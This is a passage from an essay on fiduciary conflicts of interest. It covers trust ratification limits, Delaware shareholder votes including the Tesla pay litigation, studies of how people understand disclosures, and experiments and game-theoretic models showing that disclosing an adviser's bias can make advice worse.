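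Suppose the trustee's annual report lists the sale of the house to Northgate, a company that a note says the trustee owns. The covering letter mentions the one-year limit on claims. The beneficiary cannot understand accounts and does not respond. Her silence is not ratification under section 1009, because she did not know the material facts. But if the note should have prompted her to ask about the sale, her claim ends one year after the trustee sent the report, and the trustee's company keeps the house even though she never approved the sale.

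The time limit exists because trusts can last for decades, witnesses die, and a trustee needs to be able to treat past transactions as settled. Without an adequate report, the beneficiary has five years to sue from the end of the trust, the end of her interest in it, or the trustee's death, resignation or removal, whichever comes first. The shorter limit therefore gives a trustee a reason to disclose the sale, but much less reason to explain it clearly, since a report that should have led the beneficiary to ask about the sale has the same effect as a full explanation.

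### Shareholders who vote on a conflict

Shareholders approve company directors' conflicts of interest by voting. Open Casebook notes that the doctrine governing these votes closely follows agency law. But the vote also binds shareholders who voted against the deal or never opened the documents.

The leading case in Delaware, whose law governs many of the largest American companies, is *Corwin v KKR Financial Holdings* (2015). The investment firm KKR bought a company that one of its affiliates managed. Shareholders sued, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that a fully informed, uncoerced vote by a majority of disinterested shareholders brought the deal under the business judgment rule. Under that rule, judges leave a decision alone unless it was so one-sided as to amount to waste. The court thought that investors with their own money at stake could protect themselves by voting no, and that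 they were better placed than judges to assess the price.

In Delaware, a shareholder vote is "fully informed" if the company disclosed every material fact, meaning every fact that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important in deciding how to vote. Judges do not ask how many shareholders read or understood the disclosure. This rule is easier to defend for shareholders than for a single borrower, because pension funds and other large investors employ people to read disclosures, and their votes can protect other shareholders by blocking a bad deal.

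*Corwin* does not apply to a deal with a controlling shareholder, whom the other shareholders may fear to oppose. In those cases an informed vote traditionally only shifted the burden of proof from the defendants, who had to show that the deal was entirely fair, to the plaintiff, who had to show that it was unfair.

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature amended section 144 of its General Corporation Law so that such a vote alone can protect a deal with a controller. The deal must be conditional on the vote, and an informed and uncoerced majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders must approve or ratify it. Approval by a committee of disinterested directors can provide the same protection. A deal that takes the company private needs both the vote and the committee's approval, unless it is fair. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor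 Amendments* (2026) explains that the protection covers both damages and "equitable relief", which includes an order cancelling the deal.

Opponents of SB 21 argued that the legislature had unlawfully taken power from the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, and abolished claims that shareholders already held. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v Clearway Energy Group* (February 2026), according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. The decision concerned the legislature's powers and left open how much shareholders must know before a vote counts as informed, and the best guide to that question is a case decided under the old law.

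### Tesla's 2018 vote

In January 2018, Tesla's board approved a pay plan worth up to $55.8 billion for its chief executive, Elon Musk. The plan had twelve steps, and at each one Musk would receive options over 1 per cent of the company's shares if Tesla met both a market value target and a revenue or earnings target. The last step required Tesla's market value to rise from roughly $50 billion to $650 billion. The board made the plan conditional on approval by shareholders other than Musk and his brother, and 73 per cent of the votes cast were in favour.

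Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued on Tesla's behalf. McCormick (2024), the head of the Court of Chancery, ruled for him after a five-day trial in *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al*. She found that Musk controlled Tesla for this transaction although he held 21.9 per cent of the shares. The defendants therefore had to prove that the plan was entirely fair, unless they could show that the shareholders' vote was fully informed.

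Tesla had disclosed the plan's economic terms, and the defendants argued that these were the most important facts. But the proxy statement, which Tesla sent to shareholders before the vote, repeatedly described the compensation committee's directors as independent. One of them, Antonio Gracias, had done business with Musk for over 20 years and regularly went on holiday with his family. Gracias signed the covering letter as "Lead Independent Director". The committee's chair, Ira Ehrenpreis, had known Musk for 15 years.

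The shareholders also received a misleading account of how the board set the terms. Musk proposed the size and structure of the award, and the only large change came six months later, when he lowered his own request. Ehrenpreis testified, "We were not on different sides of things." The committee did not commission the usual comparison with pay at similar companies. BCLP's *Tesla's Super-Charged Equity Award to Elon Musk Unplugged by Delaware Court* lists Musk's part in initiating the process among the facts omitted from what shareholders were told.

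These omissions mattered because few shareholders could judge whether $55.8 billion was a reasonable price for Musk's work. They could more easily rely on the claim that independent directors had spent six months on the plan, but that claim was false, which left them little basis for judging the price.

The defendants replied that the law should not require directors to accuse themselves in their own documents. McCormick answered that Tesla could have both described the relationships and stated that the board did not think they compromised anyone's independence. Some of the business links appeared in other public filings, but shareholders have no duty to "rummage" through those.

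McCormick rejected Tornetta's argument that the uninformed vote should cancel the plan automatically. She cancelled it because the defendants had failed to prove that it was fair.

### The second vote and the appeal

Tesla then asked its shareholders to ratify the plan that the court had cancelled. This time the proxy statement included McCormick's full opinion, and in June 2024 a majority of the disinterested shares present voted in favour. The defendants asked McCormick to reverse the judgment.

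McCormick refused in December 2024 to let the vote change the result. The court's rules did not allow the losing side to create a new fact after trial for that purpose. Ratification is also a defence that a party must raise in good time, and no Delaware court had accepted it after trial to change a result. Under the law at the time, a vote alone could not excuse a deal with a controlling shareholder. The new proxy statement was also misleading.

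That last finding concerned what Tesla had told the shareholders about the vote, although they had the whole judgment in front of them. Tesla suggested in its document that ratification could extinguish the claims and cure the wrongs, a legal position it later argued and lost. It had also warned that the effect was uncertain, but McCormick thought the warnings insufficient. Like the beneficiary who does not know her rights under section 1009, the shareholders may have known what the directors did without knowing what their approval would achieve.

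The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (December 2025) reversed McCormick's cancellation of the plan without deciding whether the second vote had ratified it. The defendants had also argued that McCormick applied the wrong standard to the plan and that cancelling it was the wrong remedy. The judges had "varying views" on whether anyone was liable, so they decided the case on remedy, where they agreed.

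A court can cancel a transaction only if it can put both sides back where they started. Musk had worked under the plan for six years and met every target, and the court could not give him that time back. Tornetta had abandoned his requests for other remedies, so he received $1 in nominal damages, and Musk kept the options. The judges noted that an order to surrender profits would not have required restoring both sides, but Tornetta had not asked for one.

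The Tesla litigation does not settle whether shareholders can ratify a breach after a court has found one. Section 144 as amended does not apply to it, because the case was pending before the cut-off date of 17 February 2025. Under the amended section, a shareholder without a majority, or the right to choose most of the board, counts as a controller only with at least a third of the voting power, and Musk had far less. Had the section applied, an informed vote in 2018 would have protected the plan entirely, but on McCormick's findings the vote was not informed.

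### What hindsight tells the principal

One clear advantage of approval after the event is that the principal need not imagine what the fiduciary might do. In 2018, Tesla's shareholders had no practical way to find out that the directors had not bargained with Musk. By 2024 they could read a judge's findings, based on 1,704 exhibits and the directors' own testimony.

Tesla's shareholders also had fewer options by 2024. If they had voted no in 2018, the board could have renegotiated Musk's pay. By 2024 he had already done the work, and Tesla warned that a replacement plan might mean an accounting charge of more than $25 billion.

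Tesla's success did not show that the directors had been loyal. The shareholders could see that the company had passed every target, but they had no way to tell whether Musk would have done the same work for half the options, or for none, given that his existing shares stood to gain over $10 billion for each $50 billion rise in Tesla's value. McCormick criticised the board for never asking whether the plan was necessary. Even after the trial, she found no evidence in the record from which to work out a fair award.

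The borrower has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose interest rates on new loans rise to 10 per cent in the six months before the broker confesses. Her loan at 8 per cent now looks like a bargain, so she readily forgives him. But he did not cause the rise, and Lender A's loan at 7 per cent would have been better still. The broker has to tell her about Lender A's offer because he knew of it, but he cannot tell her what a loyal broker would have found by approaching lenders he never contacted.

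The fiduciary also chooses whether and when to confess. A broker whose client is pleased with her loan risks little by admitting to the £400 commission, while one whose client is struggling with the repayments has good reason to keep quiet. Principals are therefore more likely to hear about breaches that seem to have done little harm. If the borrower never learns of the commission, she cannot ratify it. Her claim against the broker survives until a time limit ends it, but she has no reason to bring it because she does not know it exists.

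## How well do people understand the conflicts disclosed to them?

A borrower whose broker discloses a £400 commission still has to read the disclosure, know what the words mean and work out how the money might affect the broker's advice. Researchers have tested investors, mortgage borrowers and patients on such disclosures, and many fail at one or more of these steps.

### Investors and Form CRS

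In April 2018, the SEC proposed that investment advisers and broker-dealers give private investors a short summary, called Form CRS, at the start of the relationship. Advisers usually charge a percentage of the account, while broker-dealers usually earn a commission on each trade and owe a narrower duty. For firms that offer both services, the draft form described the two side by side under headings such as fees, legal obligations and conflicts of interest.

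The research institute RAND tested the draft for the SEC. In an online survey of 1,816 people, nearly 90 per cent called the form helpful, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers* (2018). About two-thirds rated the section on conflicts as easy to understand or "just right", and a third found it difficult. The Investment Adviser Association, a trade body, pointed out that the survey did not test whether anyone understood the form.

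RAND also interviewed 31 people in person. According to a letter to the SEC from the Consumer Federation of America (2018), which wanted stricter duties for brokers, many participants did not know what "fiduciary" meant, and many could not see how a firm that had to act in their interest could also have interests that conflicted with theirs. One participant seemed to follow the section on fees but, when later asked which kind of professional had a reason to encourage frequent trading, chose the adviser rather than the broker, who earns a commission on each trade. Some participants found the list of conflicts reassuring because they took it as a sign that the firm was honest.

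The federation was arguing for a position, and RAND had not designed the interviews as a full test of comprehension. But the SEC accepted in its final rule (Federal Register, 2019) that research "continues to show that retail investors are confused" about fees, conflicts and the standards firms must meet.

Kleimann Communication Group's *Final Report on Testing of Proposed Customer Relationship Summary Disclosures* (2018) describes a smaller test that covered conflicts in more detail. The federation and other critics of the SEC's proposal paid for the test, which consisted of 90-minute interviews with 16 people in three American cities. Each participant imagined having $10,000 to invest, read the draft form while thinking aloud, and then answered questions about it. Most understood that the firm might have financial ties to other companies that conflicted with their interests, but few could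 explain how those ties might affect them. Nearly all regarded such incentives as a normal way of doing business and did not object, as long as the firm put their interests first.

Readers could not have told how large the conflict was, because the SEC's draft wording let a firm disclose that it could "make extra money" on certain investments without giving an amount.

Kleimann then tested revised versions on 18 more people in Denver, Tulsa and St Louis. AARP (2018), an American organisation for older people that helped pay for the work, reported that nearly all of the 18 were still surprised by the number and types of fees. Samples of 16 and 18 are good for finding where readers have trouble, but they cannot show what share of all investors would have the same trouble.

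The SEC adopted Form CRS in June 2019 after changing it to a question-and-answer format. The agency's list of its research, *Investor Research*, last reviewed in July 2026, includes later tests of other disclosures but none of Form CRS. It also omits RAND's test, so it may be incomplete.

### Borrowers and their brokers' commissions

An experiment at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, is much closer to the case of the broker with two lenders. Mortgage lenders used to pay brokers a "yield spread premium" for loans with interest rates above the lowest rate the lender would have accepted. In 2002, the US housing department proposed that brokers disclose this payment to borrowers.

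In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), Lacko and Pappalardo tested the proposed disclosure of brokers' compensation in a controlled experiment with over 500 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. Participants compared loans from brokers with loans from direct lenders. The disclosure confused them and led a significant proportion to choose more expensive loans. It also biased them against brokers' loans, even when those loans cost the same as a direct lender's or less.

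The proposal helps to explain the bias, because it showed the broker's compensation on a broker's offer but not the lender's profit on a direct lender's offer. Suppose a bank offers a borrower a loan at 7.5 per cent, and her broker offers Lender A's loan at 7 per cent and discloses his £80 commission. Lender A pays the commission, and its loan is still cheaper than the bank's. If the borrower adds £80 to the price of Lender A's loan, or distrusts an offer with a commission attached, she may go to the bank and pay more, because a true disclosure has left her less able to tell which loan is cheaper.

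Borrowers also struggled with the standard mortgage forms, which do not cover conflicts. A later FTC study by Lacko and Pappalardo tested 819 recent mortgage customers in 12 places, and Salmon's *How to Improve Mortgage Disclosures* (2007) reproduces the main results. Nearly nine in ten participants could not identify the total upfront charges, and two-thirds did not know that they would pay a substantial penalty if they refinanced within two years. People who cannot find the price of a loan on the form will have trouble judging whether a commission has raised it.

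### Patients and trial participants

Medical researchers have measured understanding more often than anyone else, because treatment and clinical trials require informed consent. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of trial participants. About 76 per cent understood that they could leave the trial at any time, and 67 per cent understood its risks and side effects. Only 52 per cent understood randomisation, which means that chance decides which treatment each participant receives. These proportions had not risen in thirty years.

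*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed fewer studies and found poorer understanding. In most of them, only a small minority of patients understood randomisation, placebos or the risks. Part of the difference probably comes from how researchers test understanding. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (2026) notes that the field has no standard test, and a patient who can pick the right answer from a list may be unable to explain it unprompted.

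Some recent studies report high scores on plain questions of fact. In *Understanding Informed Consent* (2026), Romanian participants averaged 6.81 out of 8 after reading a model consent form. But people do much worse when they have to draw a conclusion from the facts. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025), participants answered about 90 per cent of eleven factual questions correctly, while only 35 per cent correctly answered the one question that required an inference. A single question is thin evidence, but the difference matters for conflicts of interest, because a borrower who can repeat that Lender B pays her broker £400 still has to infer that he might otherwise have recommended Lender A.

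People also overestimate how much they have understood. In *Broad consent in the emergency department* (2025), 95 per cent of patients said they had understood the form. What patients remembered agreeing to differed from the study nurse's record in 10 to 16 per cent of cases, depending on the part of the form, mostly because the patient had left the answer blank. In *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* (2022), most patients at a cancer centre felt well informed, but a fifth could not name their diagnosis correctly.

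A client's confidence that she understands a disclosure is weak evidence that she does. This is a problem for the SEC's rule on understanding, which depends on what the adviser could notice. A client who sincerely believes she understands will show no sign of confusion.

### Not reading

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part. Since the agreement was only a click away, the researchers concluded that the effort of reading and understanding it deterred shoppers.

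Patients facing an operation have much more to lose by not reading what they sign than someone buying a cheap program. Yet *Informed consent* (2025), a review of research ethics, cites a 2019 study by Agozzino and colleagues in which close to half of surgical patients signed the consent form without reading it closely.

Kleimann's interviewers sat with each participant until they had gone through the whole form, so the results are closer to the best case than to what happens when a firm emails a customer the same form.

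### Not knowing the terms

Some investors read disclosures without understanding the terms. In *Jargon in Consumer Information*, a study for the SEC, Chin, Scholl and VanEpps (2026) asked 1,575 Americans to match the names of mutual fund fees to their definitions. One was the "12b-1 fee", which a fund takes out of investors' money every year, partly to pay commission to the brokers who sell the fund. The name therefore discloses a broker's conflict of interest when it appears in a fund's documents. Only 8 per cent of participants chose the right definition, and 80 per cent said they did not know. Across the five mutual fund fees tested, participants averaged 1.31 correct answers.

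Participants in these tests could say that they did not know, but Kleimann's interviewees often guessed. Some assumed that "fiduciary standard" and a broker's "specific obligations" were two names for the same rules, because both kinds of firm were in the same industry. An investor who assumes this has no reason to ask what the terms mean.

### Not being able to judge the size of the effect

A borrower who reads the whole disclosure and knows what a commission is must still judge how much it will influence the broker. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) argue in *The Limits of Transparency* that people need a "mental model" of how advisers behave before they can properly allow for a conflict. People without one do not know what to do with the information and may ignore it.

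Loewenstein and colleagues also cite a 2006 survey by Hampson and colleagues, in which more than 90 per cent of patients expressed little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. A question about worry cannot separate patients who may have had good reason to trust the researchers from those who may not have known how such ties can affect a researcher's judgment.

Clearer writing does not solve this problem, because the broker himself may never have worked out how often he would recommend Lender B if both lenders paid him the same.

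### Too many disclosures at once

A short, clear disclosure can still go unread because the reader has so many others to deal with. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at the universities of Chicago and Michigan, illustrate this in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) by imagining a day in the life of someone who reads every disclosure. As Bubb retells it in *TMI?*, a review of the book, this person pauses the television during an advertisement to read the fine print, and then has to read everything printed on the breakfast packaging.

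A single document can also contain too much information. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* lists 14 systematic reviews of consent information. The earliest, by Edwards in 1998, found that more information generally made people more aware that they were taking part in research and could withdraw. But there seemed to be a best amount of detail about side effects, and going beyond it overburdened patients.

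Disclosures are hard to improve one at a time. If a loan broker adds a page on commissions, the borrower gets a better explanation of them but becomes slightly less likely to read the page on early repayment.

### Whether mandated disclosure fails as a method

Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that lawmakers should largely give up on mandated disclosure, meaning laws that require one party to give another information so that the other can decide better. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they argue that disclosure depends on three groups that are each likely to fail at their part. Lawmakers adopt it for political reasons, firms have little incentive to disclose well, and the people who receive the information often lack the time or skill to use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure can harm the people it should protect, as the FTC's mortgage experiment suggests.

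Ben-Shahar (2014) states the conclusion most strongly, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The claim that it cannot be fixed is the most controversial. Many bad forms show that disclosure often fails, but proving that it cannot be fixed requires explaining why better forms would fail too. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that shortening a form does not make a complicated decision simple, because the shorter version has to leave out things that matter. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urge policymakers to decide which problems really need regulation and then choose a measure that would help.

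Bubb is less willing to dismiss disclosure, and subtitled his review to say that its best design "remains TBD" (to be determined). The best evidence for his view comes from experiments that tested whether redesigned forms improved understanding. In their study of 819 mortgage customers, Lacko and Pappalardo also tested a redesigned form, and the FTC reports that it significantly improved borrowers' ability to recognise loan costs. They had earlier shown that a disclosure about brokers' pay could mislead borrowers, so their work supports both sides. Borrowers did better with a clear statement of the loan's price than with a statement of the broker's conflict.

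Chin and colleagues tested whether plainer wording helps people understand fund fees. Replacing "12b-1 fee" with "fund's marketing fee" raised the share of correct answers from 8 to 36 per cent. Across all five fees, the average score rose from 1.31 to 2.41, so participants still got more than half of them wrong on average.

The gains were smaller when people had to use the terms. In a second experiment, 500 people chose the better of two funds in each of five situations. They averaged 3.25 correct choices with the jargon and 3.46 with the plain names, where guessing would have produced 2.5. One of the new names lowered accuracy, from 86 per cent with "redemption fee" to 73 per cent with "short-term fee". In a third experiment, 493 people judged whether each of five fees could apply to an investor who sold her fund after three years. The average score rose from 2.37 with the jargon to 2.95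 with the plain names. Guessing would again have produced 2.5, so participants who saw the jargon did no better than chance.

### Simpler forms, longer conversations and teach-back

Medical researchers have tried more ways to improve understanding. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed 54 attempts, all tested in randomised trials. Improved consent forms raised understanding by 1.73 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people), longer conversations by 0.53, and videos and other multimedia by 0.30, though the multimedia gain was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

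The figure for improved forms is hard to believe. It would mean that the average reader of a new form did better than about 95 per cent of people who read the old one. The trials differed widely in their participants and original forms, and a new form looks better when the original was very bad. The gain from longer conversations is more believable, and half of the attempts to use them produced a significant improvement.

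Later trials mostly confirm that videos do little to improve understanding. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026), 87 per cent of people who read only text scored at least 5 out of 7, compared with 84 to 87 per cent of those who also watched one of three videos. In *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video* (2025), young people averaged 25.4 points whether they watched a video or went through the usual process. Nearly 15 per cent of participants did not understand why they were signing the form.

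*Video-enhanced informed consent improves patient comprehension in reverse total shoulder arthroplasty* (2026) reports better understanding among patients who watched a video before their shoulder replacement. However, the surgeons' team assigned patients by the date of their operation, so those who watched the video all had surgery in 2023 and most of the others had it later. Some other change at the hospital during that time could explain the difference.

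Teach-back means asking people to restate what they heard in their own words and correcting any mistakes. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, favours it because participants' sense of how well they had understood did not match their scores. The closest method in the review by Nishimura and colleagues is a quiz followed by feedback, and only about a third of those attempts produced a significant improvement. Even an improvement may not reflect better understanding, because someone who has just heard the right answer will probably get it right the second time whether or not she understands it.

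Teach-back would still catch some serious mistakes, such as a borrower believing that the broker's £400 commission comes off her debt. It would also show whether she had noticed that he earns more when she pays more. Neither teach-back nor a longer conversation would tell her how much the commission had influenced him. The broker would be the one holding the conversation, and he loses the £400 if a clear explanation leads her to ask Lender B for a better rate.

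## Does knowing about a conflict protect the person being advised?

Suppose the borrower understands the disclosure better than most people in the comprehension studies did. She knows what a commission is and can explain that her broker earns £320 more if she takes Lender B's loan. She can now discount his advice, but the broker knows this and may change his advice in response. The disclosure leaves her better off only if her caution helps her more than any change in his advice hurts her.

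### Jars of coins

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested in a laboratory whether knowing about a conflict protects the person being advised. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name gives the full design and figures.

The 147 participants were Carnegie Mellon University students. Some were estimators, who guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisers, who examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read before guessing. The jars held $18.16 on average.

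Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing for one more than $5 off. In one group, advisers earned money on the same scale, so both sides wanted an accurate guess. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. A bold note under the adviser's suggestion disclosed this conflict to estimators in one of these groups, while those in the other learned nothing about their advisers' pay. The experimenters also paid all the advisers for an accurate private estimate of each jar's value, which makes it possible to measure how much they exaggerated.

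| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion above adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
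| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when they knew the estimator would read about their incentive. Estimators who read the note discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict, while their advisers earned more.

The evidence that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure is stronger than the evidence about how this affected estimators' guesses. Estimators' errors grew by more than chance would explain, but the rise in their average guess could be due to chance, and the fall in their earnings is of borderline statistical significance. The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, because nearly everyone undervalues jars of coins and the inflated advice happened to push guesses towards the truth.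 Estimators still did worse because their individual guesses were further off, some too high and some too low.

### A second test with house prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore ran another experiment that avoided this problem, which became the main study in their 2011 article *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. It had 261 participants, and the estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh from a photograph, a map and the basic details of each. Advisers also had each house's tax valuation and the prices of comparable homes. Each pair stayed together for all four houses, so an adviser could gain or lose the estimator's trust. Advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand.

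The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those with a conflict suggested $236,000 when nobody disclosed it and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Disclosure led estimators to mark the advice down by $25,600 rather than $11,200, but this extra discount of about $14,000 did not offset the extra exaggeration of about $19,000. Estimators earned 87 cents a house with disclosure and $1.37 without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

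In both experiments, participants learned the true values partway through, and this did not help the estimators. Four or six rounds may be too few to learn from, but people usually buy a house or take out a mortgage fewer times than that.

### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners do not adjust enough

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. The second is moral licence, in which advisers feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

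Loewenstein and colleagues summarise the 2011 article's separate tests of strategic exaggeration and moral licence. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they feared that obvious exaggeration would backfire. The evidence for moral licence was strong. Participants judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

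Moral licence also fits the coin experiment better. An adviser who cared only about money had no reason to hold back before disclosure, when the estimator suspected nothing. Yet the advisers exaggerated by only $3.32, which suggests that conscience restrained them and that disclosure weakened that restraint. This is worrying for fiduciary law, which relies partly on professionals wanting to do right by their principals. A broker who has told the borrower about his £400 may feel that he has already done his duty to her.

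Listeners adjust too little partly because of anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. Cain and Moore showed this with 112 students who estimated quantities such as the population of the United States. Each student first saw a figure 50 per cent too high or 50 per cent too low. Some also read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. Their answers still followed the figure, and the warnings made no significant difference.

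Cain notes that most people think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, whereas much of the bias is unconscious. A borrower who is sure her broker is honest may therefore see no bias to correct for. Patients readily accept that gifts might influence doctors in general, but few believe it of their own doctor.

### Following advice one does not trust

People can also follow advice when they know exactly how bad it is. In the experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, pairs of strangers met at a research truck in Pittsburgh. One person, the chooser, picked between two dice lotteries, A and B. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98 per cent of people in a pilot test preferred it. The other person advised the chooser and, in most pairs, won a prize only if the chooser took B. Some advisers had to disclose this on the form they gave the chooser, while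 others had to keep it secret.

Among choosers whose conflicted adviser recommended B, 53 per cent chose B when they did not know about the conflict, and 81 per cent when the adviser disclosed it. The choosers could see both lists of prizes, so they did not need the adviser's expertise. After disclosure they trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

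Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar. Once both people know that one of them wants something, the disclosure works as a request. Refusing may also look like an accusation. In a related study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people imagined being patients and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. When the doctor disclosed a financial interest in it, they trusted the doctor less but felt more uncomfortable refusing, because refusing might imply that the doctor was corrupt.

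The lotteries involved small prizes, and people might resist such pressure if more were at stake. Sah and colleagues repeated the experiment with prizes worth about two and a half times as much, and the effect grew, with 36 per cent following the bad advice without disclosure and 82 per cent with it. But a $50 voucher is still a much smaller stake than a mortgage.

The pressure depends on who discloses the conflict. In a third experiment, some choosers learned of it from a private note in their instructions and knew that the adviser did not know they had been told. Of these choosers, 52 per cent followed the bad advice, compared with 84 per cent of those whose adviser disclosed the conflict in person. Choosers were also less likely to follow the advice when they could decide in private or change their minds later.

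Fiduciary law tends to produce the arrangement that puts the most pressure on the principal, because it requires the fiduciary to make the disclosure and the principal usually answers the same person. A borrower who tells her broker across the desk that he may keep the £400 might fully understand the conflict and object to it, but agree because she doesn't want to seem to be calling him dishonest. The fair dealing condition in section 8.06 might cover a broker who exploits her embarrassment, but a considerate broker can cause the same embarrassment.

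### What a perfectly rational client can learn from a biased expert

Disclosure can fail even without the guilt, embarrassment and bad arithmetic seen in these experiments. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a client who knows exactly how biased the expert is and reasons perfectly, and much of what the expert knows still doesn't reach her.

Suppose a client is deciding what share of her savings to put into a fund. The right share is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only her adviser knows what it is. Her loss is the square of the difference between the share she invests and the right share. The adviser earns a commission, so he wants her to invest more than the right share by an amount b. His loss is the square of the difference between the share she invests and that higher target. She knows b, so the conflict is fully disclosed and she fully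 understands it.

Suppose an adviser wants his client to choose a share that is larger than the right one by an amount b. Even if she knows b, he cannot credibly tell her the exact right share. For example, let b be 0.1 and the right share be 0.4. If she took his word for it, he would say 0.5. If she expected this and subtracted 0.1 from whatever he said, he would say 0.6, and she would have to subtract more.

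She can, however, believe a vague answer. Suppose he says only "a little", meaning less than 0.3, or "a lot", meaning more than 0.3, and she invests the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right share is 0.2, he would like her to invest 0.3. Saying "a little" leaves her 0.15 short of that and saying "a lot" puts her 0.35 over, so he tells the truth. If the right share is exactly 0.3, he would like her to invest 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he is indifferent between the two answers. The boundary has to be at this point, because anywhere else he would sometimes prefer to give the wrong answer.

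The same condition applies to any number of categories, and it makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b. If the narrowest has width d and there are N categories, their widths add up to Nd + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since d has to be positive, N can be at most the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. The client's expected loss with N categories is

1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

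The first term is the loss from having only N categories to describe the right share, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal widths. Without an adviser, she would invest half her savings and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Bias b | Categories N | Where the categories divide | Client's expected loss | Loss if the adviser decides for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
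| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 1 | nowhere | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In the model, an adviser with a bias of 0.05 can tell his client whether the right share is low, middling or high. With a bias of 0.1, he can tell her only whether it is low or high. Once the bias reaches 0.25, he can tell her nothing she would believe, so she does no better than a client without an adviser, even though he knows the right share and she knows exactly how biased he is. These are the best outcomes for her, and the model also allows outcomes in which she ignores him.

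The last column gives her loss if she lets the adviser choose for her. He would always overinvest by b, so she would lose b². For the two smaller biases, she loses far less this way than by listening to him and deciding for herself, because he uses everything he knows and her only loss comes from his bias. A client may therefore be wise to give a slightly biased expert full discretion, but only if she can be sure that the bias is slight.

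The model assumes that the adviser has no conscience, reputation or legal duty, and that the client cannot check anything. Cain points out that real professionals usually care about the standards of their profession, and a broker who does will tell the borrower more than the model predicts. The model's conclusion is therefore narrow but hard to dispute. When self-interest alone determines what an adviser says, disclosing his bias to the client does not lead him to share the information that the bias makes him withhold, but reducing the bias does.

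### When disclosing the bias makes advice worse

Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, extended this kind of model to clients who do not know how biased the expert is. They found that in many cases both sides do better when experts may stay silent about their bias than when they must disclose it.

In the fund example, suppose half of all advisers earn more if clients invest more, and half earn more if clients invest less, with a bias of 0.3 either way. If every adviser must disclose which kind he is, the client learns nothing useful from any of them, and her expected loss is 0.083. If she does not know which kind she has, an adviser who wants her to invest more says "a lot" whenever the right share is above 0.2, and one who wants her to invest less says it only when the right share is above 0.8. Averaging over the two, she should invest 0.66 when she hears "a lot"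 and 0.34 when she hears "a little". Her expected loss falls to about 0.058, and the advisers do better too.

Not knowing her adviser's bias helps the investor because his advice stays informative. If she knows he wants her to invest more, she ignores "a lot" because he would say it in almost any case. If she thinks he might not have that bias, she gives the words some weight. An adviser who does want her to invest more then has a reason to say "a little" when the right share is very low, because "a lot" would lead her to invest a share of 0.66, which is too much even for him.

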